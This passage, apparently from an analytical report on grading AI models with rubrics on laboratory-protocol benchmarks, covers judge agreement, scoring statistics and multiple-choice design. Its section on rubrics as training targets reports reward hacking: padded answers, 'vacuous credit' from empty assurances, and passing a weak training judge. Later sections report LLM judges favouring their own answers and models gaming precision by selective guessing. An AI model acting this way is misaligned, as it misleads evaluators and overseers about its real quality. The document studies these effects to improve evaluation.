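These scores are much higher than any model's on BenchBench-Protocol, but they don't show that the systems behind them are better. BioMARS grants half its points at the start and deducts them only for errors, while an answer in BenchBench-Protocol starts at zero and must earn every point. The tasks also differ. BioMARS is supposed to reproduce what a source says, so its rubric can treat a departure from the source as a mistake. A constraint item asks for a sensible departure from the source, so the accuracy rule would need changes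 to work there.

### Where models lose credit in BenchBench-Protocol

Sivakumar and colleagues gave nine models ten attempts at each of the 149 tasks, with web search. An attempt that ended in a refusal or an unreadable response scored zero. The last column of this table removes those attempts from the average:

| Model | Average score | Refused or unreadable | Average without those attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
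| Claude Opus 5 | 59.2% | 0% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.1% | 0% | 47.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 45.7% | 4.2% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3% | 0% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.3% | 0% | 41.3% |
| Inkling | 39.4% | 1.9% | 40.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 38.9% | 0.7% | 39.2% |
| GLM 5.2 | 36.9% | 12.1% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 34.1% | 7.1% | 36.7% |

GLM 5.2 moves from eighth place to fifth when its unreadable responses don't count, while Claude Opus 5 leads by more than 11 points either way. The last column matters more to a laboratory that can ask again, though the failed attempts may have been on harder tasks than the rest.

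The models are relatively good at reasoning from experimental evidence to a conclusion, but worse at troubleshooting and adapting procedures. Benchling gives examples of advice that sounds sensible but ignores how experiments work in practice, such as treating a sample as pure despite visible signs that it isn't, or overlooking a small change in physical technique that can spoil the result. In the Bradford assay, a model might accept a protein concentration from a cloudy sample without accounting for the light that the cloudiness blocks.

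Subject matter affects scores less. Of the six areas of biology with more than ten tasks each, all nine models score highest in molecular biology and cloning. Claude Opus 5 gets 64% there and 56% in genomics and sequencing, its weakest of the six. Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that the models differ in overall performance but not in what they are good at.

Because the scoring is additive, Claude Opus 5's average of 59.2% doesn't show how many of its answers would work. The Bradford answer with the wrong curve scores 56%, only slightly below that average. A typical answer from the model might have a flaw that serious, or it might be sound but leave out some useful details. Sivakumar and colleagues could show which is more common by reporting how often each model earned nothing on a task's heaviest criterion.

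### Expert-written and model-written criteria

Experts are expensive, so many developers ask a language model to write the rubric. *RubricBench* (2026) tests how much quality is lost by doing this. It contains pairs of answers to the same request, with a human verdict on which answer is better. A judge model picks the better answer in each pair twice, once using a rubric it wrote itself and once using a human-written one. The researchers count how often its picks match the human verdicts in each case.

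The judges did consistently better with the human rubrics, and giving them more computation to write their own didn't close the gap. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, reports an average accuracy improvement of 27% across 1,147 pairs. It also warns that a poor rubric can be worse than none.

*RubricRAG* (2026) also found that judges were best at distinguishing good responses from bad ones when they used human-written criteria specific to the question. They did worse with more general criteria or no rubric. Model-written criteria improved when the model first saw rubrics for similar questions, but they were still worse than the human ones.

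One result points the other way. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of tests that require long answers to research questions, annotators compared three rubrics for each question. Human-written rubrics won 28% of their comparisons, rubrics a model wrote from its own knowledge won 40%, and rubrics made with the study's own method won 70%.

These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. The annotators in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* judged the rubrics themselves, partly on how much important content they covered, and a model can easily write a long, thorough list. *RubricBench* measured whether a rubric led to the right verdict, which a long list can fail to do if it weights the decisive point no more than the trivial ones. The right verdict matters more for a protocol test. None of these studies used laboratory protocols, though, so the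 size of the advantage there is unknown.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) poses a more fundamental challenge to rubric scoring. Practising lawyers assessed answers to 30 legal tasks, both by scoring them against a rubric and by choosing the better of two answers. The researchers had produced the answers at three intended levels of quality. The comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, while the rubric scores had a correlation of 0.150. LLM judges showed the same pattern.

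If this holds for protocols, rubrics are a poor way to rank answers. But a comparison only shows which of two answers is better, and both might ruin the experiment. A test builder could use comparisons to check a rubric rather than replace it. If experts keep preferring the Bradford answer that scores 0.50 to the one that scores 0.56, the weights are wrong.

### Answers that list everything

An additive rubric without deductions rewards a model for saying as much as possible, since sentences that match a criterion earn points and other sentences lose none. One of LifeSciBench's example tasks has this problem despite expert review. The task supplies data from a tumour sample and asks for the one or two most promising targeted therapies, but its rubric gives points for naming five possible targets and further points for figures about each.

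Liu and colleagues print those further criteria for only one target. If the criteria for the other targets are worth the same points, the rubric adds up to 100, and an answer that discusses only the two best targets can earn at most 73. That answer would pass by at most 3 points, even though it did exactly what the question asked.

One remedy is to charge for length. HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's test of answers to medical questions, does this with a formula that the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) sets out:

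adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (length in characters − 2,000)

Each extra 1,000 characters lowers the score by about 3 percentage points. The medical model KMed-31B averages about 4,400 characters per answer and so loses about 7 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol averages about 3,100 and loses about 3.

The length penalty discourages padding more than it discourages guessing. In the Bradford rubric, the lightest criterion is worth 11 percentage points, and a 150-character sentence would lower the score by less than half a point. Adding the sentence raises the expected score if it has more than about a 4% chance of matching that criterion.

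Developers can also adjust their systems to the scoring formula. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system whose builders found that answers under 2,000 characters scored worst because they left out points in the rubric. They told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and to cut filler but never items such as doses. The average length fell from 4,383 characters to 2,789. The builders chose the length to suit the scoring formula, though doctors may well prefer the shorter answers.

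For protocols, it seems better to penalise particular additions than length, because a complete protocol has to be long and harmful additions, such as heating the Bradford samples, can be very short. BioMARS does this with a deduction for unrelated experiments. A rubric can also include a few criteria that an answer meets by *not* doing something.

### One author's preferences

Even when experts agree on the criteria, they may disagree on the weights. Suppose another author gives the four Bradford criteria weights of 3, 1, 2 and 3, because a wrong wavelength would also ruin the assay. The answer with the old curve then scores 14/18, or 0.78, instead of 0.56. It would now pass at a 70% threshold, even though the answer and the judge's decisions are the same.

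The usual safeguard is review by other experts, which both LifeSciBench and BenchBench-Protocol had. This review is good at catching false or unnecessary criteria, but it may not catch a questionable weight, because a reviewer can find every criterion accurate without asking whether one should count three times as much as another. Having two experts set the weights independently would be a better check. If the models rank differently under the two sets of weights, the test builder should report both rankings.

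### Valid routes that nobody foresaw

An expert writes a rubric with certain solutions in mind, and a model may find another. For example, an answer that used the depth correction in some plate readers would earn nothing under "Runs new standards in the plate". The expert could instead write "Converts the readings to concentrations in a way that accounts for the plate's shorter light path", which describes what the step has to achieve and leaves the method open.

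The broader wording gives the judge more to decide, and a weak judge may accept wrong answers. *RubricArmor* (2026), a study of model-written rubrics, gives examples of two defects that let wrong answers through: a missing essential criterion and a criterion too vague to exclude an error. An author who broadens every criterion to allow for unforeseen solutions risks making them too vague.

Before scoring any model with a rubric, its author can test it on answers of known quality and revise it as needed. Both good plate adaptations should get nearly full marks, and the answer with the old cuvette curve should fail. Answers from scientists who haven't seen the rubric would also be useful.

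### Rubrics as training targets

Developers also use rubrics to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a score for each answer it writes and gradually produces more answers like those that score well. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) calculates this score with the same formula as BenchBench-Protocol, except that each criterion is either met or not met. Benchling wants to turn scientific data into tasks for both training and testing models.

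Training of this kind magnifies the weaknesses of a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778 during training. Longer answers met more of the criteria that require something to be present, but length had almost no effect on whether answers met criteria that require something to be absent. The study doesn't establish that the rubrics caused the growth, but this pattern is what one would expect if they did.

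*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a clearer loss of quality. After a model was trained on rubrics for medical consultations, its score for covering the required content rose by 5 points. Its score for appropriateness, which the training hadn't rewarded, fell by 28 points to less than half of its starting value, and its answers became four times as long. When two LLM judges compared the trained and untrained models' answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of the pairs and the other in nearly all of them. However, the judges disagreed about science questions, and both preferred the trained model for dialogue and writing.

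A rising total score can also hide a decline in one part of the rubric. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that some aspects of quality got steadily worse as the total improved, because training favoured the aspects with the most criteria. A protocol rubric with ten criteria on reagents and one on calibration could have the same effect.

Models can also learn to earn credit with empty sentences. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "Vacuous Credit" for cases where a judge gives a high mark to an assurance that lacks the required content. In a Bradford answer, an example might be "Ensure that the assay is properly calibrated for your instrument," which makes a scientist no less likely to use the old curve.

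Developers can look for these problems by having a second, stronger judge score the same answers. *Rubric Dropout* does this every 20 training steps, on questions unlike those used in training, and records the share of criteria that the training judge accepts but the stronger one rejects. If that share grows, the model is learning to get answers past the training judge without meeting the criteria.

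Even if test builders keep a test's rubrics out of training, a model trained on similar rubrics may still learn to write long answers with caveats for every situation. Essential criteria and deductions offer some protection, since extra sentences can't make up for a missing standard curve, but only if the judge can tell a real instruction from an empty one.

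## Disagreement between graders

Two graders can apply the same rubric to the same answer and give different scores. Suppose an answer about a Bradford assay includes the advice, "If a sample reads above your highest standard, dilute it," and the rubric has a criterion for keeping samples within the plate's linear range. One grader gives full credit because the advice would work. Another gives half because the answer doesn't specify where the range ends. Neither has made an obvious mistake. Over thousands of such decisions, these differences may cancel out or shift a model's score.

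### Three comparisons

Comparing experts' scores shows whether qualified people can agree on how to score an answer. If two experts agree on only 75% of decisions, we shouldn't expect an LLM judge to agree with either of them much more often.

Comparing an LLM judge with experts shows whether the judge can stand in for them, while comparing two LLM judges shows how much a score depends on which model does the grading. The second comparison can't show that either judge is right, because both may give credit to a confident sentence that any technician would reject. *BenchBench-Cloning* warns that agreement between graders doesn't establish scientific validity.

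A single judge can also grade the same answer inconsistently. *Operon-S1* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps AI agents make decisions during biomedical work. When the researchers checked one of their LLM judges, it rejected a strong answer in one of five gradings and accepted it in the other four.

### Measuring agreement

*Exact agreement* is the share of decisions on which two graders choose the same level. *Agreement within one level* also counts decisions on which they choose adjacent levels, such as 1 and 2. On a scale of 0, 1 and 2, it excludes only decisions where one grader gives 0 and the other gives 2, so the figure is nearly always high.

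Graders would sometimes agree even if they scored at random. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for worse agreement. In an invented example, two graders agree exactly on 81% of decisions, and each gives level 0 to 45% of the answers, level 1 to 25% and level 2 to 30%. If they chose levels at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.45² + 0.25² + 0.30² = 35.5% of decisions. Kappa is therefore (0.81 − 0.355) / (1 − 0.355), or about 0.71.

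This plain kappa counts a disagreement between 0 and 1 the same as one between 0 and 2. *Weighted kappa* penalises larger gaps more, usually by the square of the gap, so a two-level gap counts four times as much as a one-level gap. *Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of graders and with missing scores, so it suits a study in which several experts each grade only some of the answers.

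If all the disagreements in the example are by one level, the same set of scores gives these results:

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 81% |
| Agreement within one level | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa, plain | 0.71 |
| Cohen's kappa, weighted by squared gaps | 0.87 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, all disagreements counted equally | about 0.71 |

The statistics can diverge much further when nearly every answer gets the same score. *Autorubric* (2026) compared an LLM judge with a human grader on students' science answers. About 93% of the answers met one of the criteria. The judge was usually right on that criterion, but kappa was close to zero. A judge that passed every answer would have been right about 93% of the time. In *Exposía* (2026), two instructors graded students' research proposals. On one part of the rubric, their weighted agreement, not corrected for chance, was 0.83,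 but Krippendorff's alpha was 0.00.

A low kappa like this means that the data provide little evidence of whether the graders can recognise the few bad answers, though it doesn't prove that they were careless. The lack of evidence matters for a protocol because a test builder may care most about a rare mistake that ruins the experiment.

### Two judges on BenchBench-Protocol

To check GPT-5.6 Terra, the judge for BenchBench-Protocol, Sivakumar and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 regrade 20 of the 149 tasks with the same instructions. The two judges gave exactly the same level on 81.2% of decisions and were within one level on 99.95%. These are the average scores each judge gave:

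| Model that wrote the answers | Terra's score | Opus 5's score | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.550 | 0.656 | +0.106 | 0.084 to 0.130 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.476 | 0.549 | +0.073 | 0.046 to 0.104 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.465 | 0.513 | +0.048 | 0.022 to 0.076 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.432 | 0.498 | +0.066 | 0.034 to 0.101 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.425 | 0.479 | +0.054 | 0.031 to 0.081 |
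| Grok 4.5 | 0.391 | 0.432 | +0.041 | 0.012 to 0.074 |
| Inkling | 0.383 | 0.442 | +0.059 | 0.032 to 0.088 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.305 | 0.330 | +0.025 | 0.006 to 0.045 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.295 | 0.338 | +0.043 | 0.024 to 0.065 |
| All models | 0.414 | 0.471 | +0.057 | 0.038 to 0.078 |

In their main text, Sivakumar and colleagues report no significant scoring differences between the two judges. The intervals in their appendix contradict this, because none includes zero. A difference of 0.057 also seems large enough to matter, since it is about 14% of the average score that Terra gave.

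The agreement figures don't show the shift because they count upward and downward changes alike. Moving up one level earns half of a criterion's points. If every criterion had the same weight, a rise of 0.057 would mean that upward changes outnumbered downward ones by about 11 percentage points. Since the judges differed on 18.8% of decisions, Opus 5 would have given the higher score on about 15% of decisions and the lower score on about 4%.

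The choice of judge therefore greatly affects the scores. If the 20 tasks are typical, Claude Opus 5's published average of 59.2% would have been about 70% with Opus 5 as the judge. Comparing a new model with the published scores requires using the same judge.

The ranking is more stable. The top five models keep their order, but Inkling moves above Grok 4.5, and Gemini 3.6 Flash moves above GLM 5.2. Terra had scored the models in each of these pairs within 0.01 of each other, so their order was already doubtful. Claude Opus 5 comes first under both judges, but its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol grows from 0.074 to 0.107 when it grades its own answers.

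Judges may agree less on other open-ended work. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three LLM judges from different companies applied rubrics to research plans, and their kappas ranged from 0.37 to 0.42 across fields. Sivakumar and colleagues don't report how often each judge used each level, so readers can't calculate a kappa to compare with these figures.

### Judges that favour their own model

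Claude Opus 5 raised the score of its own answers by 0.106, about twice the average rise for the other eight models. Favouritism may explain only part of this difference, because strong answers may partly meet more criteria than weak ones, which would give a generous judge more chances to award credit. Among the other eight models, those with higher scores from Terra did tend to gain more. A straight line through their results predicts a gain of about 0.077 for Opus 5, which leaves about 0.03 unexplained.

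With only eight points, that line is very rough. No expert scored these answers, so part of the gap could come from Terra scoring Opus 5 too low.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) separates bias from quality by comparing the rank a model gave its own medical answer with the ranks outside judges gave the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answers more favourably than the outside judges did, even the Qwen model, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements.

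Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias. The judges may give higher scores to answers that resemble their own, in which case anonymous grading can't solve the problem.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models acting as judges still favoured their own answers when they used a rubric and scored one criterion at a time. On a medical test and a programming test, the bias grew with the length of the answer, perhaps because long answers are harder to check. This is a concern for protocols, which are often long.

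One safeguard is to use judges from several companies. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of OpenAI's medical test HealthBench, reports a model's rank under a second judge whenever the model and the main judge come from the same developer. That may not be enough if judges also favour other models from their own company. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tests for this with a panel in which no judge scores its own answers, so any remaining preference must be for related models.

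In *BenchBench-Cloning*, GPT-6 Astra ranked first overall and judged ten of the 65 tasks. Its overall first place doesn't depend on its own judgement, because it also ranked first on the 50 tasks that only the simulator scored. Claude Mythos 5.1 regraded six systems' attempts at the 15 construct-design tasks and agreed with the reported pass or fail in 89.7% of cases, with a kappa of 0.76.

Agreement between graders was 99.3% on six tasks. Programs had graded five of these without an LLM judge. On the nine tasks where Astra had also judged the written plan, agreement was 84.4%, with a kappa of 0.65. These figures exclude the 63 of 450 attempts that Mythos refused to grade.

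### LabCompiler's check against experts

For the LabCompiler test set, Li and colleagues averaged the scores of two LLM judges, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They checked the judges against eight biologists with three to five years of research or laboratory experience. They sampled 30% of the responses, with every model and category represented, and two of the biologists independently scored each sampled response. The biologists didn't know which model had written a response or what score the LLM judges had given it.

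The check covered protocol repairs and three other kinds of output, such as robot code. Across these tasks, the difference between the experts' average and the judges' average ranged from −1.6 to +1.8 points out of 100. This is good evidence that the judges were neither much too generous nor much too strict overall. It says little about individual answers, as this invented example shows. Four models try to repair the egg-white protocol in which detergent turns the blank blue:

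| Proposed repair | Expert's score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the detergent | 2 | 2 |
| Switch to a protein assay that tolerates detergent | 2 | 0 |
| Dilute the finished sample tenfold | 0 | 2 |
| Buy fresh dye | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The two graders' average scores match, but the judge rejected a good repair because it differs from the reference and accepted a bad one that sounds plausible. The graders agree on half of the answers, which is what chance would produce with these scores, so kappa is 0.

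Li and colleagues don't report how often the experts and the judges agreed on the same response, or how often the two experts agreed with each other. They must have the data for both, since each sampled response has two expert scores.

Matching averages would be enough for comparing systems if the judges were equally accurate for all of them. Readers can't check this because Li and colleagues give the differences by task, not by system. Unequal accuracy matters when results are close. Without its memory, LabCompiler's repair score on planted errors is only 1.5 points above that of the best single model, Claude Opus 5. With the memory, the lead is 8.6 points, which a small difference in the judges' accuracy between systems is unlikely to explain.

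Gemini 3.1 Pro was also one of the models being compared, so half of its score came from its own grading. Any bias toward its own answers would have put LabCompiler, which runs on a DeepSeek model, at a disadvantage.

### How far experts agree

Nobody seems to have published a figure for how often two experts give the same adapted protocol the same score. The main protocol and life-science tests report the following:

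| Test | Expert with expert | Expert with LLM judge | Judge with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchBench-Protocol | Not reported | Not reported | 81.2% exact agreement |
| BenchBench-Cloning, construct design | Not reported | Not reported | 89.7% agreement with the reported result |
| LabCompiler | Not reported | Averages within 1.8 points | Not reported |
| LifeSciBench | Not reported | Study described, but no figures | Not reported |

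Liu and colleagues say that independent experts scored a sample of the LifeSciBench answers with the same rubrics as the automated grader. They list their measures, including correlation and agreement on pass or fail, but report none of the results in the preprint. Their rule that 90% of experts must agree applies to the questions and keys. Experts can accept a key and still disagree about whether an answer satisfies it.

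The best evidence on expert graders comes from medicine. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people guessing at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases. Correcting for this chance agreement would give a kappa a little under 0.4.

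In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.51. Disagreements about single criteria add up over a whole answer, and the total scores the two physicians gave the same case differed by 0.235 on average, where 1 is full marks. By comparison, Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by only 0.12 on BenchBench-Protocol.

A difference of this size matters less when a benchmark averages over many tasks. If the graders' differences were random and independent, averaging over 149 tasks would shrink a typical difference of 0.235 to about 0.02. But averaging doesn't shrink a consistent difference in strictness, such as the one between Terra and Opus 5.

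Experts can also agree much less on some groups of answers than their average agreement suggests. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two groups of physicians graded the same answers from 23 runs of medical AI models. For the three models with the highest agreement, agreement fell below 0.6 in only about 5% to 7% of cases, on a measure that gives met and unmet criteria equal weight. For Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, it fell below 0.6 in more than 28% of cases. A benchmark's overall agreement rate may therefore make some models' scores look more certain than they are.

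Biologists also disagree more about some kinds of question than others. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts answered questions about papers on microbes and cancer. In 7.7% of cases on multiple-choice questions and 19.8% on rating scales, no two experts gave the same answer. They were assessing papers, though, not grading answers with a rubric.

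Experts might agree more on error items than on constraint items, because a planted error gives graders something definite to look for, while an adapted protocol can be partly right in many ways. In *Autorubric*, the judge and the human grader agreed most (kappa 0.83) on a question that asked students to find the errors in someone else's answer, and least (kappa 0.44) on a question whose rubric gave credit for partial explanations.

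### Why graders disagree

When two graders disagree about an answer, the reason is usually one of these:

| Cause | Bradford example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague criterion | "Handles calibration appropriately" | The graders agree on what the answer says but interpret the criterion differently |
| Grader error | One grader overlooks the sentence about new standards | That grader changes the score after seeing the sentence |
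| Different laboratory experience | One grader has a pipette that measures 4 µl reliably, and the other doesn't | They agree once they know which pipette the laboratory has |
| Scientific dispute | Whether a depth correction makes the old cuvette curve acceptable | They still disagree when both have all the facts |

Changing the rubric can greatly improve agreement between graders. *OmniVCBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about cell biology, had annotators score the same 72 answers with two rubrics. The original was a critique checklist that gave points for discussing rival explanations and the limits of the evidence. The replacement focused on what the answer proposed. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.47 to 0.77.

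Borgohain and Mariathas found a much weaker effect of wording. Criteria that required a value judgement produced more disagreement than factual ones, but the difference explained only about 1% of the variation. These findings don't conflict, because HealthBench's criteria had already been through a consensus process, so the physicians weren't comparing a good rubric with a badly matched one.

A poor rubric can also do harm that agreement figures don't show. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), LLM judges' scores differed by about 0.08 to 0.09 with or without a rubric. With a rubric, the scores of different writers' answers had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.28, so the judges could still tell good answers from bad ones. Without a rubric, it was only 0.043, so the differences between judges outweighed the differences between answers. The questions without a rubric were mostly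 creative or other free-form writing, which may explain part of the gap.

Graders' overall strictness seems to explain little of the variation in their judgements. In HealthBench, consistent differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of this variation, differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. That remainder reflects carelessness and a physician's experience with a particular illness, among other causes, so these figures don't show that experience is unimportant. Similarly, a biologist who is no stricter than colleagues overall may still be very strict about pipetting.

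Borgohain and Mariathas also separated cases with missing information from cases where medicine has no clear answer. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. If graders would otherwise disagree 20% of the time, this would raise the rate to about 39%. Real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect, possibly because many of the criteria concern whether an answer admits uncertainty or seeks more information, and physicians can agree on this even when they don't know the right treatment.

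This is encouraging for test builders, who can add missing information to a question but can't settle a scientific dispute. However, missing context explained only about 3% of the variation, so adding it won't remove most disagreement.

Physicians also disagreed most about answers of middling quality. This is partly arithmetic, since physicians disagree by definition when only half of them accept a criterion. But a smaller effect remained when Borgohain and Mariathas estimated each answer's quality without using the vote in question. Graders will probably also disagree most about protocol answers that earn partial credit.

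### Reducing disagreement

Test builders can *calibrate* graders before grading starts. The graders all score the same few answers, compare results, and agree on how to treat cases such as "dilute if necessary". An LLM judge can be checked in a similar way. Hou and colleagues gave their judges a strong answer, a deliberately weakened one and an empty one for each of three tasks. On a data-analysis test, the strong answers scored 93 to 100, the weakened ones 44 to 59 and the empty ones 0. For a Bradford item, the weakened answer could be the one that uses the old cuvette curve.

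Subtracting a fixed amount from a generous judge's scores wouldn't work well, because the inflation can differ between the models being graded. As a judge, Opus 5 raised GLM 5.2's score by 0.025 and its own by 0.106.

Splitting a criterion can remove arguments about partial credit. "Keeps the samples within the plate's linear range" could become "Says that samples above about 0.5 mg/ml need diluting" and "Multiplies the results by the dilution factor". Each is easy to mark as met or not met. The author then has to divide the original weight between them, or dilution will count for twice as much as before.

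If graders still disagree, another expert can *adjudicate*, or decide which score to use. Protocol tests could also copy the design of *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), in which three senior physicians who hadn't helped write the rubrics scored each criterion without seeing each other's decisions. Their majority vote became the reference for checking the LLM judge.

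To find out how well a physician does on the same test, the researchers compared each physician with the other two, and a fourth decided when those two disagreed. They considered the judge acceptable if it did at least as well as the lower quartile of the physicians, or if its confidence interval included the physicians' average. The second criterion is easier to meet with a small sample because the interval is wider.

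Adjudication takes a lot of expert time. In *Exposía*, an instructor needed one to two hours to grade and comment on a single research proposal against 36 criteria. If grading a protocol answer took half an hour, three experts who each graded one model's answers to all 149 tasks in BenchBench-Protocol would need more than 220 hours in total.

Adjudication also replaces differing scores with a single score. This is right when one grader overlooked a sentence, but it's misleading when experts disagree about the science. In that case, a test builder can keep the spread of scores. If three of five experts accept an answer that uses the depth correction, the answer could get 0.6 for that criterion, or the report could give the model's score under each expert's grading.

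The easiest way to raise agreement is to drop items on which experts disagree, but this may remove the questions that require judgement. In the study of papers on microbes and cancer, complete disagreement on multiple-choice questions occurred only on certain topics, such as whether a sample was large enough and whether the results applied to African populations. Without those topics, the test would measure a model's ability to find facts in a paper better than its ability to evaluate the paper.

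Dropping items that graders disagree on can also inflate scores. Suppose a model gives good answers to 90% of 80 settled items and 40% of 20 disputed ones. Dropping the disputed items raises its score from 80% to 90%, though the model hasn't improved.

Whether to drop an item should depend on why the graders disagree. The author can add a missing pipette size to the question or rewrite a vague criterion. If experts have all the facts and still disagree about whether to use an old standard curve, the item may be worth keeping in a separate group, where a model gets credit for explaining the risk of each choice.

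## Multiple-choice and free-response versions of the same question

Frederick J. Kelly introduced multiple choice in 1916 as a quick and objective alternative to grading essays, as Chandak and colleagues recount. It is objective because graders can't disagree about which option a test-taker picked. But adding options to a question also changes what it measures.

### Choosing an answer and producing one

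Suppose a question asks how to run the Bradford assay with only a plate reader. In free response, the test-taker has to realise unprompted that the old standard curve no longer applies. In multiple choice, one option mentions new standards, and a test-taker who would never have thought of them may still recognise the idea as sensible or reach that option by ruling out the others. For example, a test-taker can reject an option that puts 5 ml of liquid into a well that holds a third of a millilitre without knowing much about the assay.

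A free-response question tests whether someone can produce the fix, while a multiple-choice question tests whether they can recognize it among the options given. Both skills are useful. Comparing three published plate methods is similar to answering a multiple-choice question, but a scientist whose assay has just failed has to come up with a fix without a list of options.

Options can also hinder test-takers. A test-taker who would use 10 µl of sample, but finds only 4 µl among the options, has to work out what the question writer had in mind. Similarly, Chandak and colleagues found that language models typically solved the question in their own way first, and if their answer wasn't listed, they started again or checked the options one by one.

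### Correcting for guessing

The standard correction assumes that a test-taker knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. With n options per question, the expected score a is k + (1 − k)/n, which rearranges to:

k = (a − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

With four options, a score of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60%.

The correction doesn't account for elimination. Suppose a test-taker knows 40% of the answers and can rule out two of the four options on every other question. Guessing between the remaining two adds 30 points, so the score is again 70% and the formula again gives 60%, although the test-taker could have produced only 40% of the answers unaided.

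Another approach is to let the test-taker decline to answer. LAB-Bench includes an option for insufficient information and reports three figures. *Accuracy* is the share of all questions the model answered correctly, *coverage* is the share it attempted, and *precision* is the share of attempted questions it got right. Accuracy is therefore precision times coverage. A model that attempts 60 of 100 questions and gets 45 right has a coverage of 60%, a precision of 75% and an accuracy of 45%.

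Precision helps readers judge how far to trust the answers a model gives, but a model can raise its precision by choosing which questions to answer. Rodriques reported that some models achieved above-chance precision on LAB-Bench's cloning questions by declining the hard ones and guessing on the easier ones, without knowing how to work out any of the answers.

### Writing distractors

A good distractor is a wrong answer that attracts people who misunderstand the subject. Sherman, Herman and colleagues (2020), in *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity*, describe six years of work on two 25-question tests in which every question had one best answer and four distractors. They found it fairly easy to think of two or three promising distractors but hard to think of a fourth.

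They based many of their distractors on misconceptions that students had revealed in hour-long interviews. They now recommend the simpler method of giving students the question without options and collecting the popular wrong answers. For the plate-reader question, this would probably yield the old cuvette curve as a wrong answer very quickly.

The options also have to be similar in length, structure and wording, because any difference can give away the answer. Chandak and colleagues measured how much such differences help by training a small language model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. On MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions with four options each, the model was right 39% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, many of them written by GPT-4 Turbo, it was right 41% of the time, against 10% for guessing.

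This shows that the options contain clues, not that models normally rely on them. Without the special training, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Still, a language model used to write distractors for a protocol test may leave similar clues.

### When a distractor is a valid adaptation

For an error item such as the blue Bradford blank, the rival explanations are natural distractors because the evidence in the question rules them out.

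An adaptation item has no such evidence, because any procedure that works is a correct answer. Here is a first attempt at options for the plate-reader question, with samples of about 0.4 mg/ml in a plain buffer:

| Option | Result for a 0.4 mg/ml sample |
|---|---|
| A (key). 4 µl of sample and 200 µl of dye, with standards run the same way in the plate | 0.40 |
| B. 10 µl of sample and 200 µl of dye, with standards run the same way in the plate | 0.40 |
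| C. 4 µl of sample and 200 µl of dye, with the old cuvette curve | 0.24 |
| D. 100 µl of sample and 5 ml of dye in each well | None, because it doesn't fit |

The question writer included B as a wrong answer, believing that changing the ratio of sample to dye would spoil the assay. It doesn't, so A and B are both right, but the key lists only A. An expert has to guess between them, while someone who shares the writer's mistaken belief confidently picks A.

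The obvious repair is to give B the old cuvette curve as well. But A would then be the only option with new standards, and a test-taker with a vague idea that standards matter would find it at once. A balanced set of options avoids both problems:

| Sample in each well | Curve | Result for a 0.4 mg/ml sample |
|---|---|---|
| 4 µl (key) | New standards in the plate, 4 µl each | 0.40 |
| 10 µl | New standards in the plate, 4 µl each | 0.97 |
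| 4 µl | Old cuvette curve | 0.24 |
| 10 µl | Old cuvette curve | 0.58 |

Each volume and each curve now appears twice, so no option stands out, and Beer's law shows that every distractor gives a wrong result. However, the question now tests whether test-takers know that standards and samples need the same treatment, not whether they can adapt a protocol.

Sherman and colleagues had the same problem. In one trial, many more people chose a particular distractor than the intended answer. The team decided that the distractor had some merit and narrowed its wording until it was clearly worse. They also found that experts who rejected the official answer had usually made an assumption that the question didn't state. Biologists would do this too, for instance by assuming the laboratory has a pipette that can measure 4 µl.

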